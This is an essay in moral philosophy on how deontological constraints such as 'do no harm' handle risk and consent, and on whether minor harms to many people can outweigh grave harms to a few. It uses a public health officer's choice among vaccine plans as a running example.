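Someone who knowingly accepts a risk usually cannot complain that others wronged her by imposing it. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, discuss constraints that rest on what an individual is entitled to object to. If the constraint against killing is of this kind, an informed volunteer who dies of the vaccine has suffered a terrible loss, but the officer has not broken the constraint.

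The one death under Offer then no longer counts in the harm column, but it still counts in the wellbeing column. Offer now causes no deaths that the constraint forbids, so it scores as well as Lottery on harm. Even an absolutist may therefore choose Offer, which saves more lives.

Consent also counts against Compel. If the volunteer's death is weighted as an ordinary death, Offer scores 76 − 1 = 75 at every weight. If none of the four people killed under Compel has consented, Compel scores 94 − (4 × weight), which is below 75 at any weight above 4.75. Some of the four might have volunteered if asked, but under Compel nobody asks them, and guessing that they would have agreed does not count as consent.

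The officer can easily overstate how much consent she has, because attending a clinic does not show that a volunteer was informed or free to refuse. A parent who brings a child consents on the child's behalf, some adults come only because an employer threatens to dismiss them, and others have never heard that the vaccine can kill. If the person who dies under Offer is such a child or adult, the death counts as a harm after all.

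Autonomy also limits what the officer may do to people who come to no harm. A resident who refuses the vaccine, receives it anyway and stays healthy still has a complaint, though she does not appear in the table. How serious her complaint is depends on whom the compulsion protects. If most of the 18 further deaths that Compel prevents are among people who would have refused, the officer is saving them from their own choices, as a doctor would by forcing a transfusion on a competent patient. If most are among neighbours whom the refusers would have infected, the refusers are putting others at risk, and "do no harm" counts partly in favour of compulsion. The officer should find out which is the case before she treats a refusal as decisive.

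### When an act might kill someone

So far the officer has known exactly how many people each plan will kill. Most people don't know the effects of their choices so exactly, and Lazar thinks "first do no harm" can only sensibly mean avoiding harm given the information one ought to have. This doesn't settle how large a risk is too large.

Huemer sets out three ways an absolutist can treat acts that might kill an innocent person. She can forbid any act that has any chance of doing so, but this would rule out almost everything, including driving a friend to the airport, which could kill a pedestrian. She can forbid only acts that are certain to kill, but hardly anything is certain, so her constraint would almost never apply. Or she can set a limit in between, such as a 1 per cent or 10 per cent chance of killing.

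Absolutists could instead forbid only intentional harm, since people usually know what they intend. This is an absolute version of the *doctrine of double effect*, which treats harm as a side effect more leniently than harm that someone aims at. A driver does not aim to hit pedestrians, and the officer does not aim to kill anybody. But Huemer points out that absolutists would still face the question about risk. Suppose someone deliberately shoots a man who is probably a murderer but may be innocent. The harm is intentional, but the absolutist still has to decide what probability of innocence makes the shot forbidden.

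A limit on risk is open to the same charge of arbitrariness as a threshold on lives, and it has a further difficulty that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found in 2006. In their case, *Two Skiers*, two people are skiing down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten others. You can stop each skier only by shooting him. You believe that you ought to shoot a skier who means to kill, and that you must never shoot one who has no idea what he is doing. For each skier there is a probability *p* that he is innocent, and the two probabilities are independent. The chance that at least one is innocent is

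1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Suppose your limit is 10 per cent and *p* is 8 per cent. The limit permits each shot on its own but forbids shooting both skiers, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would then be 0.16 − 0.0064 = 0.1536, or about 15 per cent. If you assess each shot separately to avoid this, a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet would have to use two, because the single shot would exceed the limit.

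Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it is right to do both. The condition "whether or not" matters because someone defusing a bomb may be able to cut either of two wires safely when cutting both would set it off. Shooting one skier, by contrast, does not make the other more likely to be innocent.

An absolutist might give up the principle and apply her limit to the total risk from everything a person does over time. Huemer replies that such a limit would eventually force a criminal court to close, because however careful the judges are, after enough trials they will almost certainly have punished someone innocent. If each juror has her own limit, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need 99 per cent certainty to convict the next defendant, while a new jury would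 need only 95 per cent.

Patrick Hawley proposes a two-step rule that first excludes every option whose risk of causing harm exceeds the limit, and then chooses among the rest. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, tests the rule on a doctor who has thirty patients and two drugs. For each patient, there is a 90 per cent chance that drug A would cure them and drug B would harm them, and a 10 per cent chance of the reverse. Drug A is the better choice for each of them. But the chance that it suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so giving it to everyone is about 96 per cent likely to harm somebody. If the limit is 95 per cent, Hawley's first step excludes this option. Giving drug B to any of them would be riskier still, so if the doctor has to treat them all, the rule excludes every option she has.

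### Counting the risk to each person

Aboodi and colleagues answer Jackson and Smith by applying the limit to each possible victim separately. On their view, a skier can object to the risk that you are killing him unjustly, but not to the sum of his risk and another man's. Each skier's risk is 8 per cent, below the limit of 10 per cent, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The court can also stay open, as long as no single defendant runs too high a risk of wrongful punishment.

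One objection is that risks can also add up for one person. Lee-Stronach describes a patient who needs three treatments. If each has an independent 8 per cent chance of harming her, each risk is below the limit, but the chance that at least one treatment harms her is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22 per cent. The doctor is permitted to give each treatment but not all three, so the problem of the two skiers also arises with a single patient. One could count the treatments as separate acts, but Lee-Stronach objects that this looks contrived to get the desired answer.

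Huemer's objection is more damaging. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end it in three ways, each of which would save far more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are civilians. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit is a 10 per cent risk per person, Joe may not shoot the brother, but he may destroy a city, because each civilian in the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent. A rule that allows the certain killing of a million civilians but forbids a 10.1 per cent chance of killing one is not a plausible way to respect individuals.

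The vaccine case has the same structure on a smaller scale. If 40,000 people live in the port district, Compel exposes each of them to a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from the vaccine. That is far below 10 per cent, so the person-by-person limit would permit Compel even though the officer is certain that four people will die. An officer who relies on this limit should ask whether she would still choose the plan if she had a list of the four names. If she would not, her decision depends too much on not knowing who will die.

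### Strict priority, bounded scores and plain weights

Instead of setting a limit, one can score each act by both the probability and the seriousness of a killing. An absolutist can do this with *strict priority*, which ranks acts first by a score for avoiding what is forbidden and uses a second score, for everything else, only to break ties. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an act scores −1 on the first scale if it breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so an act with a 2 per cent chance of breaking it has an expected score of −0.02.

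Strict priority gives consistent but extreme answers. It forbids driving medicine to a dying village if the trip adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a pedestrian. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priority by combining it with a rule for ignoring very small probabilities. But Lazar objects to such cut-offs in general, because their results depend on how the possibilities are described. Suppose a firefighter may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1 per cent, and there is a 3 per cent chance that the wind will change and blow a controlled fire towards a town. She cannot ignore that chance, but if she divides it into four equally likely wind directions, each has a probability of 0.75 per cent and she can ignore them all.

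*Bounded scoring* puts benefits and harms on one scale and caps the value of doing good. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Nobody may then do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. But a 10 per cent risk of killing has an expected value of 0.1 × −1,000 = −100, so a person may take a risk of up to 10 per cent if enough lives are at stake. According to the encyclopedia, several authors take this approach, including Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*.

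Suppose that saving *n* lives is worth 100 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 10), which approaches 100 as *n* grows but never reaches it.

| Lives saved | Value | Largest acceptable risk of killing one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5% |
| 90 | 90 | 9% |
| 990 | 99 | 9.9% |

One drawback of the ceiling is that one should save 990 people for certain, which is worth 99 on this formula, rather than take a 98 per cent chance of saving a million, which is worth only about 98. The case of the two skiers also causes problems again. If each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, shooting one counts 40 against, while saving ten people counts 50 in favour. Shooting both counts 80 against, but saving twenty people counts only about 67 in favour. So you should shoot only one skier, because the second ten lives add only about a third as much value as the first ten. The second ten people could reasonably ask why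 their lives are worth less when someone has already saved ten strangers. Lee-Stronach accepts that the method needs a principled account of whether to assess single acts or whole sequences of them.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues for the ceiling on the grounds that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. If a government secured everyone's happiness by torturing a child, the happiness would not justify the torture however many people shared it, because the torture spoils the moral value of producing it. This makes sense of a ceiling on what wrongdoing can achieve, but it is less clear why the value of rescuing a second group should fall when a rescuer runs only a small risk of wrongdoing.

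Huemer recommends replacing absolute constraints with a simple weight. If a certain killing counts as much as 20 deaths that one fails to prevent, an 8 per cent risk of killing counts as 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 deaths. Shooting one skier then counts as 1.6 deaths and saves 10 people, and shooting both counts as 3.2 deaths and saves 20, so shooting is permissible in both cases. Driving is also permissible when the risk is small and the trip is worth it. Some deontologists object that this treats a reckless act that happens to hurt nobody as if it had been harmless. The weight could be adjusted using Lazar's view that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that she was innocent, because taking the larger risk shows her more disrespect.

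A plain weight is the easiest of these methods to defend because it fits all of the cases above. Anyone who adopts it has to accept that saving some number of lives would justify killing.

### Tarsney's argument for a limit of one half

Absolutists who cannot accept that may still be able to defend a limit on risk. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from a principle that hardly anyone disputes, that we should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though it pays nothing on heads, because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and only it has a chance of paying $2. It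 is hard to see what reason anyone could have to choose the first.

In Tarsney's example, you have a ticket for a big game, but you vaguely remember promising to help your friend Petunia paint her house at the same time, and you can't reach her to ask. The argument assumes that keeping a promise is better than anything you could gain by going to the game, and that breaking one is worse than anything you could lose by missing it. It also assumes that, promises aside, you would certainly prefer the game, with the game worth 20 to you and painting worth 5. Let *p* be the probability that you promised.

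| Chance of a result at least this good | Paint | Go to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise (worst) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 − p |
| 20 | p | 1 − p |
| Keeping a promise (best) | p | 0 |

If *p* is at least one half, it is at least as large as 1 − *p*, so painting is at least as good as the game in every row and you must paint. If *p* is 0.49, the game has a 51 per cent chance of a result worth at least 20 and painting only a 49 per cent chance, so neither option dominates and you may go to the game. The same argument applies if you know what you said but doubt whether it was a binding promise, perhaps because you were on strong painkillers at the time.

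This answers the objection that the limit is arbitrary, because the limit follows from the structure of the choice. It also changes with the facts. If there is a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and you will have a miserable time, the limit falls to 0.4. Setting the limit this way also avoids multiplying infinite values, which would make even a slight risk of breaking an absolute duty as bad as breaking it for certain.

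But a limit of one half is far too lax for killing. Tarsney grants that a judge should not punish a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. The argument shows only that higher risks are forbidden, so stricter principles could still be justified on other grounds. It also treats white lies and killings alike. It fits promises better than "do no harm", because it assumes that fulfilling the duty is a supremely good result. Keeping a promise to a friend may be such a result, but a doctor who leaves a harmful drug in the cupboard has merely avoided doing something terrible. If we score her restraint as an ordinary result, the bottom row of the table disappears. Using the drug then always has some chance of a better result than leaving it alone, so restraint never dominates, however dangerous the drug.

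Tarsney treats the case of the two skiers as two choices, one about each man, even if you carry out both with a single bullet. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you have just one choice, and shooting both may be wrong because of the total risk. Tarsney admits it is very odd that whether you may kill two people depends on whether you could have killed just one.

Tarsney also gives an argument that makes absolutism look hard to sustain. Suppose it is permissible to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. Then a thousand people may each take that risk, and one person may take it a thousand times in her life. It should not matter if she takes all the risks at once by pressing one button, if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if she knows their names. But she is then knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000. An absolutist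 has to reject one of these steps, though each changes only something that seems morally trivial. Tarsney thinks the least bad step to reject is the one that combines a thousand separate choices into one.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

People differ in how much risk they will accept for a gain, and an agent who decides for others has to use somebody's attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that can afford either to cut air pollution, which would lengthen everyone's life by about six months, or to prevent fatal road accidents, which would add three months on average. The second policy does less good in total but protects a few people from losing decades of life. A person who cares only about her average prospects prefers cleaner air, while a sufficiently cautious person prefers safer roads.

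Lara Buchak argues that when we know someone's attitude to risk, we should use it to assess how a decision affects her. For example, the government may have to choose safer roads if the public is cautious enough. Luc Bovens argues that someone who decides on another person's behalf may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be. Buchak's view seems better when a competent patient has told her doctor what risks she will accept, since extra caution might then deny her a treatment she wants. Bovens's view is more attractive when nobody can ask the person, as with an unconscious patient who has left no instructions.

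Deference makes less difference to the vaccine case than one might expect, because if a resident's only possible outcomes are living and dying, a cautious person and a bold one should both prefer whichever plan gives them the better chance of living. A resident who would accept a higher overall chance of death to avoid dying from the vaccine cares about how she might die, or perhaps distrusts the officer's figures, which is different from being cautious about risk. If she distrusts the figures, the officer should explain them. If she understands them and still minds dying from the vaccine more, the officer has no reason to treat her as confused, and under Offer she can act on that preference by staying away.

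## Adding up benefits and burdens across people

The officer's wellbeing column is based on the assumption that lives add up, so that preventing a net 90 deaths is better than preventing 75. Few people object to this when everyone at risk would lose the same thing. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) starts from two choices in which the people at risk would lose different things. In both, a rescuer can save either one person from death or some larger number of people from a lesser harm, which is paralysis in the first choice and a mild headache in the second.

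Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life or spare many others a lesser harm, which is paralysis in one case and a headache in another. *Full aggregation* is the view that enough small benefits can always outweigh one large loss. On this view, she should prevent the paralyses if there are enough of them, and the same goes for the headaches. Someone who refuses to aggregate would save the dying person in both cases, however many others there were. Many people would let a large number of paralyses outweigh the death, but no number of headaches. This fits *limited aggregation*, the view that smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

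Surveys suggest that many people outside philosophy share part of this reaction. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve reviewed the evidence in *Balancing small against large burdens* (2018) and concluded that a sizable share of the public would put saving a life before any number of cures for minor ailments. Common methods of setting health-care priorities can instead put enough minor cures before saving a life. Some critics distrust the reaction because nobody can picture a billion headaches. Mann (2026) tries to answer this objection in *The Relevance View*. If trouble with large numbers fully explained the reaction, people should also refuse to let a billion cases of paralysis outweigh a death, but most don't.

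### Do the numbers count at all?

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued that a rescuer need not save the larger group, even when everyone faces death. Suppose one person needs all of a drug to survive and five others need only a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. His main reason is that nobody suffers the sum of five deaths, since each person who dies loses one life. He also thought that the one person could keep the drug if he owned it, and that a stranger could make the same choice on his behalf.

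Several replies accept that nobody suffers the sum of the harms. Suppose the rescuer can save either A or both B and C. B's claim is as strong as A's, so those two balance each other and C's is left over. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that C's claim should break the tie, because a coin toss would treat the case as if C were not there. Steuwer (2021), in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, points out that a lottery weighted towards the larger group would also take account of C. The argument therefore shows that C must make some difference, but not that the rescuer must save B and C. Steuwer still favours balancing, and compares it to pairing off the members of two sets to find the larger one, which requires no adding up. Henning, in *Numbers without aggregation*, also defends saving the greater number without giving combined claims extra weight, starting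 from the idea that the people affected have a claim to a say in the decision.

Full aggregationists find less to object to in adding up welfare. Critics often complain that it ignores the separateness of persons by treating people as interchangeable, like dollar bills in a fortune. According to *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, someone who cares about each person for her own sake will feel torn between two equally worthy lives but can still make trade-offs. Taurek is right that no one suffers five deaths, but his coin flip could leave a million people to die for the sake of one, which hardly anyone can accept.

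### From one death to many headaches

Refusing to aggregate is also hard to accept in Tomlin's paralysis case, since the rescuer would have to let a billion people become paralysed to prevent one death. But if she lets paralyses add up to outweigh a death, it is difficult to deny that milder harms can too. Suppose that 1,000 lost arms are worse than one death, and that a million lost fingers are worse than 1,000 lost arms. We can continue through broken fingers, sprains and severe headaches, with each harm slightly milder than the last and spread over many more people. If every step is correct, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

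The steps don't require exact measurements of pain. The blog post *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* replaces pain with the weight of an object crushing someone, which can be reduced a little at a time.

A critic of full aggregation could reject one of the steps, but would then have to accept that, for two harms barely different in seriousness, no number of cases of the milder one could outweigh a single case of the other. Most limited aggregationists instead deny that the verdicts on neighbouring pairs carry over to the two ends of the sequence. Larry Temkin is prepared to consider this even for "better than", which is a large concession. Tomlin thinks it is a much smaller concession for "ought to be chosen over", and shows that even utilitarians should agree. Suppose a prize must go to one of three candidates. Other people would be happiest if A won and least happy if C won, but C would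 be miserable about losing to A in particular. A utilitarian might then have to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. C's misery explains this cycle, so a limited aggregationist needs a similar explanation for cases where lives compete with headaches.

Two simpler ways to stop many headaches from outweighing a death don't work. If a death were infinitely bad, no number of paralyses could outweigh it either. If the total badness of headaches, and of each other kind of harm, had a limit instead, Steuwer observes that beyond some very large number of serious disabilities, a rescuer would have to prevent one headache rather than one more serious disability.

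### Which claims are relevant?

Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and receiving very painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. It seems wrong to leave him there until the match ends, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. Scanlon argues that this is because missing part of a match is not serious enough to be "relevant" to what Jones is suffering. Kamm applies the same idea to a rescuer who can either save A's life, or save B's life and cure C's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat should not decide whether A or B lives.

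Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. In plain words, it has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off she would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it.
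5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, giving stronger claims more weight.

Voorhoeve counts a claim as strong enough to weigh against a stranger's if the person who has it could permissibly put it first. Someone with a headache would have to forgo her own cure if that were the only way to save a stranger's life. She therefore cannot complain when a rescuer, who has no special reason to favour her, makes the same choice. The same is true of each person with a headache, so a million of them have no more ground for complaint than one. But a person may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life, so her claim is relevant, and enough claims like hers can outweigh the stranger's.

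Victor Tadros rejects this explanation. *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (Hart 2022) reports that he thinks it is a basic moral fact that some claims lose their force beside others. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, accepts the link with what people owe one another but notes that what they owe doesn't always depend on comparing two individuals. For example, a person may have to give up both her legs if that would spare enough other people from losing one leg each. Voorhoeve's test is still the most useful of these explanations, because it gives someone who is unsure whether a claim is relevant a question to ask about an ordinary rescue.

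Relevance can make a rescuer's decision depend on people she will not save. Suppose she should cure 100 mild impairments rather than 10 severe ones. If she learns that she could instead save a dying person, the mild impairments become irrelevant, and she should cure the severe ones. John Halstead objects that it would then make sense for her to pay to find out whether a dying person is there, even though she knows she would not save that person. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that it would be disrespectful to pass over a dying person to cure a mild impairment, but not to cure several severe ones. Tomlin finds this reply convincing, and turns to cases where it does not apply.

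### Groups with mixed claims

In these cases, saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, and saving ten from mild impairment outweighs saving one from severe impairment. But mild impairment is irrelevant when weighed against death. Voorhoeve's fourth clause is ambiguous here, because it could require a mild claim to be strong enough relative to the strongest claim in the other group, or relative to the strongest claim in either group.

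Suppose the rescuer compares each claim with the strongest claim in the other group. Group A has one dying person and Group B has ten people facing severe impairment, so she should save B. Then one person facing mild impairment joins A, and a billion such people join B. The new claim in A counts because it competes only with severe impairments, while the billion new claims in B don't count because they compete with a death. If B was only slightly ahead, the one extra claim can make the rescuer switch to A.

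Comparing every claim with the strongest one in either group avoids this result, but it means that adding a person in need to a group can count against helping that group. A lifeboat crew can reach either Group A, where 100 people face mild impairment, or Group B, where ten face severe impairment. On this view, the crew should go to A. If they then learn that A also contains a dying person, they should go to B instead, because the death makes the 100 mild claims irrelevant and ten severe impairments outweigh one death.

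These invented weights fit all of Tomlin's assumptions: 99.5 for a death, 10 for a severe impairment and 1.01 for a mild one.

| Choice | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death or ten severe | 99.5 | 100 | B |
| After one mild claim joins A and a billion join B | 100.51 | 100 (the billion count for nothing) | A |
| 100 mild or ten severe | 101 | 100 | A |
| After a dying person joins A | 99.5 (the 100 count for nothing) | 100 | B |

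Respect cannot explain these switches. In the billion case, the rescuer was already prepared to let one person die for the sake of ten others, and it can't be more disrespectful to save the same ten along with a billion more. In the lifeboat case, the crew abandon a group because it contains someone whose life they could save. Tomlin had been willing to accept Voorhoeve's kind of view but gave it up because of these cases. Tomlin thinks we are left to choose between full aggregation and a different version of limited aggregation.

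Later versions match claims in stages instead of classifying each one as relevant or irrelevant at the outset. In the lifeboat case, the ten severe claims balance the death, which leaves almost nothing in Group B to weigh against the 100 mild claims in Group A, so the boat keeps going. In the other case, the ten severe claims again balance the death, but the billion mild claims far outnumber the one on the other side, so the rescuer stays with B.

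Matching claims in stages lets minor claims matter when larger ones balance, so Kamm's sore throat case comes up again. Hart thinks a rescuer should toss a coin between saving one person's life and saving another person's life while also curing a sore throat. But if the second group contained a dying person and 100 people about to lose a hand, Hart thinks the rescuer should save that group, even though no number of lost hands could outweigh a death directly. Hart concludes that there are two tests of relevance, a strict one for outweighing a claim and a looser one for breaking a tie. This fits the cases, but it adds a second boundary, and its position has to be justified too.

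Tomlin's other objection is about budgets. Suppose a hospital has enough money to save a dying patient cheaply and also treat either a few severe impairments at enormous cost or a very large number of mild ones cheaply. If the dying patient's claim makes the mild impairments irrelevant, the hospital must spend what remains on the few expensive patients. It would then be ignoring the mildly impaired out of respect for someone it is already saving. A better rule would settle the dying patient's case first and then compare the remaining patients, although Tomlin doubts that this works when the hospital decides not to save the dying patient. Mann also answers Tomlin's objections. In her thesis, she argues that when there are three or more options, claims should give reasons for choosing one option over another, not just reasons for an option.

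### Horton's dilemma

Horton extended Tomlin's argument to every limited view in *Always Aggregate* (2018). Hart restates it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2025) with four harms, each twice as serious as the next: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. A lost finger is irrelevant to a death but relevant to the other two harms.

Suppose a hospital must send its resources to one of two wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. The resources should go to A. Then 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in A, and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in B. A has gained more patients than B, and each of A's new patients has more to lose than any of B's. Yet on some limited views the hospital should now switch to B, because the five lost limbs outweigh the death and the 1,000 lost fingers outweigh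 the paraplegias. Views with this implication fall on what Hart calls the first horn of the dilemma.

A view that keeps the resources in A runs into the second horn.

| Choice | Which to prevent on a limited view |
|---|---|
| One death or five lost limbs | Five lost limbs |
| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 lost fingers | 1,000 lost fingers |
| One death or 1,000 lost fingers | One death |
| 100 paraplegias or five lost limbs | 100 paraplegias |
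| One death and 100 paraplegias, or five lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | One death and 100 paraplegias |

The choice in the last row combines those in the first two rows, yet the sides that lost there win in the last row. Hart shows that no limited view can avoid this kind of reversal. The third and fourth rows combine into the same final choice, and in those rows the sides with the death and the paraplegias win. So whatever a limited view recommends in the last row, it must contradict its recommendations in one of the two pairs of rows.

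Hart concludes that limited aggregationists should avoid the first horn and accept the second. It makes no sense for a group to lose because its newcomers are more numerous and more seriously threatened. But values often fail to add up when things affect one another. A bookend is worth more with its pair, and eleven excellent footballers may lose to a team that plays better together. When the wards combine, the hospital can compare the lost limbs with the paraplegias, which are closer in seriousness to a lost limb than a death is. The limbs then no longer balance the death, and the fingers are irrelevant to it. Hart also thinks this gives patients a better explanation, because it is easier to accept a loss for the sake of people in a similar position.

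Horton had anticipated such a reply. Suppose you have two buttons on your left, one to prevent the death and one to save the five limbs, and two on your right, one to prevent the paraplegias and one to save the fingers. You may press one button on each side. If your arms are too short to press both at once, you seem to face two separate choices and should save the limbs and the fingers. With longer arms, you could make a single choice and save the dying person and the people facing paraplegia. It is absurd for the length of your arms to determine whom you should save.

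Hart answers that timing doesn't matter. If pressing a button on the left leaves you free to press either one on the right, you have two choices, however long your arms are. You have a single choice only if something ties the buttons together, such as a shared wire that forces you either to save the limbs and fingers or to prevent the death and paraplegias. This solves the problem of arm length, but it is strange that you should save the limbs and fingers without the wire and must not save them with it, since the wire only removes other combinations. Full aggregation never has this result, because it lets the 1,000 fingers outweigh the death from the start.

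### Many small choices

Horton (2020) gives another argument against limited aggregation in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*. In the first case, you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that someone else will die. It seems that you should, since people drive to the chemist for aspirin at some risk to pedestrians. In the second case, you can cure a zillion headaches, but one random person is certain to die as a result, so you may not do it. Horton then describes a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each one cures a headache and gives another person a ticket in a zillion-ticket lottery whose winner dies. It seems that you should press each button, as in the first case, yet pressing them all would kill one random person, as in the second. The argument resembles Tarsney's about a thousand acts that each carry a small risk of killing someone, except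 that the benefits here are trivial.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the trouble arises even in a case without any risk, so tiny probabilities are not its source. Suppose 20 lost arms outweigh a death, 20 lost fingers outweigh a lost arm, and no number of lost fingers outweighs a death. A rescuer knows she will make three choices between groups of people on different islands.

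| Day | She can save | On a limited view she should save |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday night she has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had chosen the other group each day, she would have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers.

Wu replies that the argument combines two ways of making decisions over time. On the *immediate perspective*, the rescuer considers only what each day's choice will affect, so she saves the arms on Monday. On the *planning perspective*, she considers where the whole series will lead, so she saves the two lives. Each perspective is coherent by itself, and the contradiction comes from requiring both. Other plausible views face the same difficulty. Someone who regards tea and coffee as on a par may choose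 tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. She ends up with both drinks, when she could have had both and two dollars.

Horton objects to both perspectives. If the rescuer could choose all three outcomes at once on Monday, the immediate perspective would require her to save the larger numbers, though it forbids her to reach the same result day by day. On the planning perspective, her duty on Monday could depend on whether her weak heart will last until Wednesday. Wu observes that each objection to one perspective relies on the other. That removes the contradiction, but limited aggregationists must still choose between the perspectives, and the planning perspective seems better for a rescuer who knows what choices are coming. It is strange for Monday's duty to depend on her heart, but less troubling than knowingly saving half as many people from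 every kind of harm. A health authority is usually in her position, because it sets policies for choices it expects to face again.

### Unequal risks

Lazar asks how a limited view should treat harms that are only probable. Headaches should not outweigh a high risk of death, or the view would hardly ever apply outside thought experiments. But they should be able to outweigh a low enough risk, or nobody could permissibly take a painkiller with possible side effects and then drive. The view should also permit long runs of small risks. For example, a town should be able to plant trees beside its roads for their beauty, even though it can expect that one will eventually contribute to a fatal crash. When the harms are the same, many small risks should be able to outweigh one large one.

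Averaging over outcomes doesn't satisfy these requirements. Suppose a man has a 99 per cent chance of having a fatal illness, and there is an independent 10 per cent chance that a billion people are about to have headaches. A doctor can treat either the man or all of them. Saving him is worth 1,000,000 and curing each headache is worth 1, but curing headaches is worth nothing if he is ill.

treat him: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

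treat the others: 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

The headaches take priority because there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that he is well and the others are not. With a larger crowd, the headaches would take priority even if he were almost certain to be ill.

Lazar's preferred rule determines how much risk one person would have to accept to prevent the harms that other people can expect to suffer. Nobody has to accept a 90 per cent risk of death to prevent headaches, however many there are. But Lazar thinks a person plausibly would have to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million of them. A further clause covers risks of the same harm. If one person faces a 50 per cent risk of death and ten million others each face a one-in-a-million risk, a doctor who must choose should protect the ten million, about ten of whom would otherwise die.

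The rule allows a town to plant its trees even though someone will probably die as a result. This makes limited aggregation workable, but it then mainly protects people who individually face a high risk. It gives little protection to the eventual victim of a risk that thousands share.

Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, shows that uncertainty can cause trouble even when nobody has to trade a large risk against a small one. Suppose that, without medicine, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million on island C will each lose a finger. Your ship is in dense fog between two of the islands, but you don't know which two. You can reach either of them, though people on the farther one will have a stressful wait.

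| Your position (one-in-three chance of each) | Nearer island | Farther island | Better choice on a limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | A: one death | B: 1,000 arms | Farther |
| Between B and C | B: 1,000 arms | C: a million fingers | Farther |
| Between C and A | C: a million fingers | A: one death | Farther |

Wherever you are, it seems that you should head for the farther island rather than the nearer one. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue either way, and people on the farther island would have to wait longer. So everyone would prefer you to head for the nearer island. A limited aggregationist must either reject the islanders' unanimous preference or refuse a choice that seems right in every situation. Full aggregation avoids this conflict because the million fingers outweigh the death when you are between C and A, so the nearer island is better there.

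The islanders' preference is more persuasive, since going to the farther island would improve nobody's prospects. Accepting it means judging the options by each person's prospects rather than by the actual outcome, and people also disagree about whether to do this when judging fairness.

The dispute over small risks matters more when populations are very large. Curran (2025) considers philanthropy meant to benefit the far future, which may contain a quadrillion or more people. Under full aggregation, a tiny improvement in each of their chances can outweigh saving many lives today. Under a limited view that judges people by their prospects, such small improvements might not count against a present death at all.

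### Fevers in the vaccine case

Suppose that Compel also gives 5,000 people a day of fever that they would avoid under Offer and Lottery, and that one such fever is a ten-thousandth as bad as a death. On full aggregation, the fevers together are as bad as 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5 of a death, so Compel's wellbeing score falls from 90 to 89.5. On a limited view, the fevers don't lower the score, because a person would have to put up with a day of fever to save a stranger's life.

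Compel remains well ahead on wellbeing either way. It would take 150,000 fevers to cancel its lead of 15 over Offer. If the port district has 40,000 residents, giving every one of them a fever would reduce its lead by only 4. The ambiguity in Voorhoeve's rule does not affect the result either, because there are deaths on both sides. Compel prevents 18 more deaths than Offer and causes 3 more. If those deaths count equally, 3 of the 18 prevented deaths offset the 3 caused by the vaccine, and the fevers cannot outweigh the remaining 15.

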